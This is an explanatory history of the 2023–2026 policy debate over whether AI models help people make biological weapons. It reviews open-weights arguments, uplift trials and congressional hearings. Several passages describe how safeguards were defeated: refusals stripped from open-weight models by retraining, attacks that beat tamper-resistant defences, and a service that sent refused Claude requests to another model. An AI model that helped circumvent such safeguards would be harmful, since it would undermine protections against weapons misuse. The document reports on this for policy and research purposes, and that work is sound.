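David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, testified to the Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, almost a year after the experiments. In January 2024, he had argued in *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that bad actors could easily disable the safety features of open-source AI systems. Unlike Tristan Harris, he could rely on published tests to support this claim.

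### Dangerous compared with what

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the most developed reply to the warnings in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024. They asked critics to show marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, the internet and other technology. They proposed that analysts first name the threat, how serious it already is and what defenses exist, then assess what the open model changes and how easily defenders could adapt.

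They applied this test to earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. But they thought open models had made the problem of nonconsensual sexual images considerably worse, which supports the example Blumenthal gave in July 2023.

This is a better version of Zuckerberg's reply because it does not assume that a model is harmless when some of its answers are online, and it specifies what evidence would change the conclusion. It also puts most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable if developers can reverse a model's release but harder to defend if they cannot, because thousands of people may have downloaded the model before anyone proves that it adds a great deal of danger. Matheny's proposal to test the largest models first avoids this problem without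 presuming the result.

If reviewers accept each new open model that is about as dangerous as the last one, small increases in danger could add up to a large one that no single review would catch. Comparing every release with a world that has no open models would overstate the danger it adds, since nobody can withdraw the models already released.

The US Commerce Department adopted much of the marginal-risk approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which its National Telecommunications and Information Administration published on 30 July 2024 in response to an order from President Biden. The agency concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for particular signs of danger and be ready to act on them. The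 agency did not go as far as Bengio, who had asked in July 2023 for an end to large releases. Its conclusion was closer to Amodei's view that existing models posed limited risk but later ones might pose more.

### Later evidence

Researchers tried to meet the challenge Amodei had set for advocates of open release. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models to keep their safeguards through thousands of steps of hostile retraining. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, posted that December, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat defenses that had looked durable.

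*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described a more promising approach, which was to remove text about dangerous biology before training so that an attacker had less knowledge to uncover. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier defenses had withstood. However, the models were small and could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. As of 2025, people could still remove refusals from open models, but developers had a partial way to limit what an attacker gained by doing so.

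OpenAI tested the added danger before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. It was slightly ahead of existing open models in biology, but OpenAI decided the difference was too small to prevent release. The test was close to what Matheny had asked for in 2023. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its finding applies only to that model and the alternatives available that summer, which included models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

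The finding also becomes less reassuring as models improve. If the leading developers of closed models are right about how much their newest systems could help extremists, an equally capable open model would add real danger once someone removed its refusals. The extent of that danger depends on whether such models help untrained people in practice, which the uplift studies that began in late 2023 tried to measure.

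Amodei and Zuckerberg still disagreed in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that were helping China develop powerful open-weights models, but he did not propose a blanket ban. Zuckerberg argued the next day that making powerful AI broadly available would protect people from a future in which a few companies and governments controlled it.

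## October 2023 to 2026: testing the claims about biological weapons

In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that AI might supply all the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. At the time, nobody had published a study comparing people with and without access to a model. The first two came out in January 2024. In the summer of 2025, researchers had 153 beginners attempt the work in a real laboratory.

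### Where the footnotes led

In late 2023, for the essay *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn checked the biology sources cited in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of biological weapons. Each source had to show both that models could supply information people could not easily get elsewhere and that a lack of such information was what stopped people from making biological weapons. The second requirement matters because better information would change little if the obstacle were equipment or materials.

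Hardly any of the sources passed. Some concerned chemistry software, and one was a policy statement. The policy paper cited the GPT-4 system card, which Altman had sent to the Senate that June, as evidence that the model could re-engineer harmful compounds. According to 1a3orn, the passage was about compounds publicly available online. The remaining citations led to Anthropic's statements about its unpublished study and to the MIT classroom exercise. The exercise had no control group, and several of the other sources also cited it.

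The essay also criticized a newer experiment from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Participants with some training in biology had asked Llama 2, including a version without refusals, how to obtain a virus that caused a historical pandemic. They learned several of the necessary steps but not all. Again, nobody had tried the same task with only a search engine.

One of the SecureBio experiment's authors, speaking personally, agreed in a reply that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had considered a comparison with search engines but decided against it. The author stood by the main claim, that more capable open models would widen access to pathogens, and saw models as useful mainly as cheap tutors for questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior student in the laboratory. The author asked whether people who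 were sure that models would not help with weapons would also bet that models would have no effect on drug research over the next 3 to 10 years.

That is a good challenge because the two kinds of work need many of the same skills, but 1a3orn had a good answer. If the useful questions are innocent ones about ordinary laboratory work, closed models will answer them too, so restricting open models would not stop anybody.

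The essay suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of the research, might have paid for the conclusion it wanted. A commenter pointed out that the foundation had also funded the institute behind a paper the essay cited for the opposite view. According to a footnote in the policy paper, existing models were not too risky, and 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. By the end of the exchange, the SecureBio author and 1a3orn agreed that these experiments had not shown the models of 2023 to be dangerous, but they still disagreed about how much to infer about later ones.

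### Two trials in January 2024

RAND ran the first published comparison of attack planning with and without a chatbot. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

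Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two groups' scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so a plan with excellent logistics but unworkable biology still scored low.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for teams with a chatbot. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND reported no statistically significant difference and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with.

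The data do not support a conclusion that strong. The result could mean that chatbots do not help, or that the experiment was too small to detect the help they gave. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study therefore could not rule out an improvement of 0.8 points, which would have raised the average plan's score by almost a quarter. The chatbots would have had to add about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement.

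A team's members seem to have mattered more than its chatbot. RAND added three teams with chatbots to test the effect of different backgrounds. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around refusals, came first, but mainly because they read scientific papers carefully. Only four experts scored their plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

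One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The study was therefore a poor test of Amodei's forecast, which was about models without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI reported a larger trial on 31 January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest used only the internet. Of the participants given GPT-4, only the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

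Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Anthropic's models, wrote five research tasks covering the stages of an attack. Its experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with access to the model than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness, meaning how many of the necessary details an answer included, was 0.82 points higher for biologists and 0.41 points higher for students. Neither group worked faster with the model. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and described the effect as "at most a mild uplift".

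The results were not statistically significant partly because OpenAI made so many comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by luck, so researchers who make many comparisons use a stricter threshold. OpenAI's correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. With 25 people in each group, a test that strict has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average person with GPT-4 would beat about 88% of the people without it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that.

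Such corrections guard against false alarms, but as OpenAI itself pointed out, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake in a safety test. GPT-4 most likely helped biologists a little. Amodei had warned about people without training, but the effect on students was smaller and less certain, though some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around refusals.

OpenAI also found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It inferred that access to a laboratory, or the expertise to use one, was more likely than information to be the obstacle. If so, a chatbot that only finds information faster would fail the second of 1a3orn's tests.

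### Two readings of the same evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reviewed the research and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology "are not supported by the available scientific evidence". This fairly described the published studies but did not show that the concerns were wrong, because the trials had been too small to detect a moderate effect and had tested models from 2023. The paper limited its conclusion to the models of the time and called for more rigorous testing as models improved.

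Six months later, RAND published a working paper that reached the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that earlier assessments had wrongly assumed that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, or unwritten laboratory skill. As a counterexample, they described a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also listed steps in making a pathogen that a model could explain in words. They judged that three models, including the open-weights Llama 3.1 405B, could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

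Their paper is useful against the claim that tacit knowledge is an absolute barrier, since one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It is much weaker evidence about how often an untrained person would succeed. They chose a man who had succeeded, and he worked in chemistry, without a modern chatbot. They tested whether the models' guidance was accurate, not how often novices fail when they follow it.

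### Companies tighten their safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. They include filters that check prompts and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related material, and stronger security to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them.

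Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* stated that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4's abilities required the new standard. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger protections when a model reaches a danger threshold or when the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic did not claim that its decision proved Opus 4 could help a beginner make a weapon.

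Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented new experimental evidence from several controlled trials. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude. Biodefense specialists found that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than those with the internet alone and made substantially fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

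Anthropic called this an important update to RAND's 2023 experiment because models had improved so much since then. Better models probably explain part of the difference in results. But Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards for its trials, while RAND's teams had lost time to refusals, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better models.

OpenAI took a similar step. In June 2025 its executives said they expected coming models to reach the "high" level of biological risk under its own rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). They were most worried that the models would help people who did not really understand what they were doing. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* set out plans to monitor use, restrict access and train models to handle sensitive requests safely. The company wrote that it was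 not acceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for "high" risk in place as a precaution.

These decisions show that the companies took the risk seriously enough to use filters that can also block legitimate biologists. They are weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger will sometimes act when there is none.

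### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

The strongest evidence that models help beginners comes from tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

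The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted without AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

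Tests of laboratory work had different results. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, but eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The research group Active Site then ran a far larger trial, funded by the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio and an industry body through which Anthropic contributed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks of the summer of 2025 in a laboratory near Boston. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet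 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff taught safety but no biology, and the people who checked the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both rates were lower than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial (about 40% and 19%) and lower than a survey of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted (27% and 12%).

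Only nine people finished, so this result does not show that models were useless. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues found more evidence that models helped when they looked at partial progress. On the task of growing human cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. The estimate still makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

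The group with AI models and the group without them both named YouTube as their most useful source. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think less of them, while people without models grew more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

Some observers took the result as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects the world from amateurs. To check this, a team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) focuses on a task that requires choosing the right pieces of DNA before starting any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with access to models as making the right choice. Many had ordered the correct pieces along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had gone into their last attempt with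 a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice what the earlier count implied. But people who chose correctly may have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice at this stage and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. They thought a new trial might find more uplift.

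If they are right, Amodei and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both missed an earlier obstacle in 2023 when they treated unwritten knowledge as the main one. In this task, many beginners failed before that point, at a step that a competent model could have done for them. Jia, Bostock and Mak went further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Over half the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells, which gives their argument some support. It also weakens the case against AI in particular, since those people managed without it.

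### How Amodei's forecast turned out

Amodei told Hawley that he would aim for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". His two to three years, counted from the hearing, ended between July 2025 and July 2026. His written testimony said there was a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, models would supply "all the missing pieces". People have interpreted this warning in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

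If his claim meant that models would know the material, he was largely right. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists in a 2025 test of practical problems in virology. Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from below the experts' level on that test to comfortably above it within a year. "All the missing pieces" was still too strong for the summer of 2025, when models were recommending the wrong DNA to Active Site's beginners, but it was considerably closer to the truth by late 2026. His suggestion that there was an outside chance of this happening in 2024 is harder to judge. The trials published in January 2024 do not support it, but the three models that impressed Brent and McKelvey all came out later that year.

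**Novices perform better with them.** Here the answer depends on the kind of work.

| Trial | Models | Refusals or filters | Work | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Mid-2023 | On | Attack plans | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI, students | Mid-2023 | On | Written research tasks | 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Off | Weapon acquisition plans | Much higher scores |
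| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | On, with little effect | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Off | Laboratory work | Typical task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but possibly no benefit |

Most of RAND's teams included someone with experience in biology, so they were not all novices. Even so, the results for written work changed greatly between 2023 and 2025, as Amodei had predicted. The benefit in the laboratory was modest and uncertain, and that result is closer to what he was warning about because an attacker has to make something. Active Site also supplied the equipment and materials and let people do the tasks separately, which a real attacker could not count on. But the models it tested were more than a year old by late 2026, so its estimate is probably too low for current ones.

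Nobody has shown that AI makes biological attacks more likely, and it may be impossible to show with experiments. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and most of the 36 killed no one. Large attacks are so rare that three years without one would be unsurprising even if AI had doubled the yearly chance. Amodei's condition about guardrails makes the claim even harder to test. Companies did add guardrails, so the absence of an attack may mean that they worked, that he overestimated the danger, or that few people wanted to try.

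Reports of attempted misuse come closest to direct evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) listed biology among the areas in which the company had stopped suspicious activity since December 2025. Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the users were scientists and that Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate. These cases are closer to Matheny's warning of March 2023, about trained people working faster, than to Amodei's warning about amateurs.

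According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, one group of researchers was using a service that automatically sent any request Claude refused to another AI model, so Anthropic's filters alone could not stop the group from seeking an answer elsewhere.

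## 2023 to 2025: how members repeated the evidence in questions, letters and bills

Members of Congress were repeating the witnesses' warnings while researchers were still preparing the first controlled trials. Some versions made a warning stronger or applied it to a different danger, while others were more careful than the original testimony.

### Blumenthal's timelines

Richard Blumenthal restated the witnesses' forecasts twice on 25 July 2023. In his opening speech he said that "a number of you" expected the most severe biological dangers within two years. He added that the wait might be shorter, because chips were getting faster and more numerous and algorithms more effective. Amodei was the only witness who gave such a date in spoken testimony, and he said two to three years. He had already used these trends to justify that forecast in his written testimony, so Blumenthal was counting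 them twice.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed version, the second restatement changed both the subject and the date of the forecast. Blumenthal said he thought all the witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was not decades off, and that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". He may have meant the second part as his own guess, but most listeners would have attributed both parts to the witnesses.

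| Witness | What he had said that afternoon | Blumenthal's restatement | The witness's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A substantial risk of biological misuse in two to three years | All agree that superhuman AI is not decades away, and it is perhaps a couple of years away | Biological risks in two to three years; truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later |
| Bengio | Human-level AI "within a few years or decades" | Same | A few years, but possibly "a couple of decades" |
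| Russell | Many researchers see human-level AI "on the horizon" | Same | No date |

None of the three had given a date for superhuman AI. Amodei's date was for people using AI as a tool, and Bengio's range was for AI as capable as a person. Blumenthal applied the near end of both forecasts to superhuman AI, a more distant and more frightening development. He then described an AI that could, on its own, create a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply.

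The corrections were easy to miss because Blumenthal had not asked about dates. He had asked whether humans could develop countermeasures and whether a new government body should do it. Amodei said yes and mentioned his dates in passing. Bengio said "I completely agree" before adding that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the timeline because nobody can predict research. Russell also began by agreeing. Nobody told Blumenthal that he had misstated the testimony, and he moved on to the next senator without correcting his statement.

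He was closer to Amodei's view than to Bengio's. Later in the hearing, Amodei said truly autonomous AI might come "not much longer" after the two to three years, but by the end he put it at "some unspecified period after that". Bengio thought two decades was a real possibility. In July 2025, a couple of years after the hearing, no AI system was yet superhuman in general, but Bengio's range has not yet ended.

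Blumenthal used the short timeline to argue for a new agency. The case for an agency did not depend on that timeline, since Bengio wanted urgent regulation despite his uncertainty. But the two dangers call for different measures. Safeguards on chatbots and checks on synthetic DNA orders might stop a person who wants to make a virus, but they would do little about an AI system that its developers could not control.

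The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, then repeated one of the restatements in altered form. On 4 August its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) quoted Blumenthal's opening remark about two years. In the official transcript he speaks of "the biological, most severe dangers", but the group's version is "biological [dangers and] most severe dangers". The added words make the two-year forecast seem to cover severe dangers of every kind. The group also quoted Bengio at length on laboratories and treaties but left out his mention of a couple of decades.

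### The $800 claim in a sworn hearing

On 19 September 2023 Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, chaired a hearing on threats from advanced technology before a Homeland Security subcommittee. She said in her opening statement Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but less to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI helping terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. The official transcript is the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

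Hassan's main example came from the previous week's closed AI Insight Forum. She said "an AI researcher" had told senators that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to give instructions for developing a biological weapon. This was Tristan Harris's claim about Llama 2. He had made it in private and not under oath. By repeating it in her question, Hassan put it in the public record of a hearing with sworn witnesses.

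Her version left out some of what a listener needed to judge the claim. She did not name Harris, say that he led a group campaigning for regulation, or mention Mark Zuckerberg's reply that the information was on the internet.

She called the episode a "jailbreak", but Harris had described removing the safety controls from the model itself, not getting around them with a cleverly worded request. His claim was important because Meta could not correct the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, and the word "jailbreak" obscured this.

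Hassan asked Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, whether bad actors might use AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons. In his opening remarks, Alstott had said that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. He answered Hassan less definitely, saying that there was a risk but that he and his colleagues were "in the process of identifying what the size of that risk is". RAND was comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI, and he could not discuss the unfinished results.

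Both of Alstott's statements could be true, because a tool can help even if nobody knows how much. But a senator who heard only the first would have thought the matter settled. RAND's results, published in January 2024, showed that teams with chatbots had done no better than teams without them. Alstott also mentioned "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving terrorists and biological weapons, but the details were classified.

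Unlike the July panel, this one included a witness who doubted the warning. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that some advances might be less transformative than people thought, and gave chatbots and dangerous pathogens as an example. He said the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott, who disagreed with him about the chatbots, also recommended screening.

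Hassan did not ask Murdick about his doubts. She told him that jailbreaks could disable guardrails and create "enormous potential for dangerous outcomes". She introduced this with "As we heard earlier", but no witness had yet mentioned jailbreaks. She then asked whether the government should fund research into fundamentally safe AI. She had proposed that AI hardware should eventually run only such systems. Murdick supported the research but said that, as far as he knew, nobody had a clear idea how to build such controls into hardware.

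Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, described a study he had seen in which business consultants with access to AI usually produced better work than those without it. It was the only completed experiment with a comparison group that anyone described that day. Romney still counted himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. After the opening statements, he said he had understood about half of the recommendations, and he asked who in government should be in charge.

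### Inglesby's footnotes

Inglesby (2023), in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, gave the biological warning to a Senate health subcommittee on 8 November, at a hearing mainly about AI in medical care. Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked the senators to prioritize two dangers: AI might make it easier to recreate extinct or rare viruses, and it might help people design new ones.

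Inglesby wrote that leaders in AI had named biological risks among their most serious concerns. His first source was the Reuters report on the July hearing, in which Bartz had left out Amodei's words "incompletely and unreliably". The official transcript was not yet in print. Amodei's warning thus reached another Senate hearing through a news report, without its main qualification. The article supported Inglesby's point that people in the industry were worried, but it was not evidence of how well the models had performed.

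He also cited a member of Congress, Representative Anna Eshoo, who had urged federal officials to address biosecurity risks from AI in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members were therefore not simply repeating what witnesses told them in 2023.

Inglesby relied on "early technical studies" by nongovernmental teams as evidence of the danger. He had been briefed on the studies and found them "quite worrying", but he did not name the teams or describe their results. He also cited Anthropic's public account of its testing, but as an example of a company trying to understand the risk. He called the evidence preliminary and wrote that AI "could in the foreseeable future" make such viruses easier to create.

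Inglesby's main recommendation was that Congress require every buyer of synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen orders. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required this only of organizations with federal research funding. The recommendation needed less evidence than his warning, because screening could stop someone whether they learned how to make a virus from a textbook or a chatbot, so it would be useful even if AI gave no extra help. The wider rule would still leave a gap, because about 60% of the market was outside North America.

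He also pointed out a weakness in the order's text, which required companies to report the results of safety tests on certain powerful models but not to run the tests. It was also unclear what the government could do about a model that failed.

### What the letters and bills cited

Democratic Senator Ed Markey, who chaired Inglesby's hearing, had introduced two bills on AI and biosecurity with Republican Senator Ted Budd in July 2023. One would have required the health department to assess whether AI could help people develop pathogens or weapons, and the other would have required a plan for responding to such threats. The bills came a week before Amodei testified, so they could not have drawn on his testimony. Matheny's warnings and the MIT classroom exercise were already public, but that does not show that either prompted the bills.

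Evidence from Hassan's hearing is easier to trace. On 16 April 2024, Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the senators preparing a plan for AI legislation. They proposed federal oversight to guard against AI-assisted biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published the letter with 28 footnotes, so readers can check its evidence.

The senators cited four witnesses from three hearings, including Alstott and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens had told the Senate Energy Committee on 7 September 2023 that a small group with sufficiently powerful AI "could develop a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". The senators cited no one from the July hearing, not even Amodei, whose testimony was the best known on the subject.

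Their account of Alstott's testimony was milder than the original. He had said that AI could already assist with attacks that would cause pandemics, while they wrote that advanced models "could facilitate or assist" in the development of extreme risks. They did not mention Murdick's doubts from the same hearing, but they acknowledged that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, which was close to his point. They argued that the danger would be greater if one tool collected that information for people without expertise.

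For research on biological weapons, they relied on familiar sources: the MIT exercise, Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum and a 2023 RAND report. They concluded only that certain models "could produce outputs that could assist" in making weapons or carrying out an attack. The sources supported that conclusion, though they did not show that a chatbot was more useful than a search engine.

A more serious problem is that the senators cited RAND's earlier report on the red-teaming project instead of the January 2024 results. The footnote gives an access date of 18 December 2023, so the staff may have found the report before the results came out. But other footnotes have dates in February 2024, when the results were already public. The letter also omits OpenAI's January 2024 trial. Its readers therefore did not learn that two groups had tried to measure the added danger, or that neither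 had found a statistically significant effect.

The senators' citation of the chemistry experiments by Boiko and colleagues was also out of date, though this mattered less. They used the April 2023 preprint four months after *Nature* had published the reviewed version. They also called an online article by Matt Korda an "alarming study". Korda had obtained instructions for a dirty bomb from a chatbot, and the senators quoted his acknowledgment that the initial results contained information "broadly available online".

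The senators proposed versions of three measures Alstott had recommended: reports on large computing clusters, checks on their customers and an assessment of powerful models before release. When Romney asked where to put the new powers, Alstott suggested an independent agency or the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. In their letter, the senators listed a new agency, Commerce, Energy or a committee of several agencies. But they cited Alstott only on the threat and the government's lack of authority to deal with it. They took the threshold for the largest models from Biden's executive order, which also covered computing clusters and foreign customers, so the footnotes do not establish that Alstott shaped the proposal's design.

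The framework's four categories covered only misuse by people. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) asked the senators to include AI systems that become hard to control even when their users mean well. The institute has long studied that danger, and Bengio and Russell had made it central to their July testimony.

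The plan's intended readers showed little enthusiasm for it. In June 2024, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that a bipartisan Senate report had largely sidestepped the threat to humanity. Romney told Roll Call that nobody in the United States had yet taken regulatory action to restrict AI's most dangerous uses.

That December the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, the senators based the bill on the April framework. The documents connect Alstott's testimony to a letter that cited it, and the letter to the bill, but they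 do not show that the senators would have acted differently without him.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing program for advanced AI and would bar developers from releasing such systems unless they took part. Unlike the Romney framework, it covers loss of human control. Both sponsors had heard Amodei recommend safety tests in 2023. Altman, Bengio and Russell also recommended them, and Alstott had proposed assessments, so the bill's resemblance to their testimony is not enough to trace it to any one witness.

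Members could also support testing without relying on the biological evidence. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to give its AI Safety Institute a larger role, arguing that the United States needed to understand and predict China's progress in AI.

### Members who had doubts

The leaders of the House Science Committee questioned the quality of AI safety research. In December 2023 its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and several colleagues wrote to NIST, the federal standards agency, which was setting up the AI Safety Institute and planned to fund work by outside groups. They objected that AI safety researchers often relied on one another's findings and had not revised their work when experts in the relevant subjects criticized it. The members wanted NIST to hold the groups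 it funded to normal scientific standards.

The letter's signers had good reason to complain, since witnesses that year had cited one another's warnings and papers that drew on the same few experiments. But the weakness of the evidence did not show that the danger was small, and the better remedy was to pay for stronger studies. The signers' request for higher standards in a field that NIST was about to fund is compatible with that.

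Members at the House Oversight hearing of 21 March 2024 were more openly hostile to regulation, but they hardly discussed the evidence for catastrophe. Nobody mentions biological weapons in the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, said that the biggest national security concern was losing the American lead to China. Tim Burchett, another Republican, feared that Congress would end up hurting something it did not understand by regulating it.

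Their best argument was legal. Biden had based his executive order's reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry to produce what national defense requires. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of three witnesses critical of the order, said that there was no shortage of AI for the law to remedy and that the government was instead using it to collect companies' secrets. That objection could be correct even if Amodei was right about biology, because a serious danger does not by itself give a president the power to respond to it.

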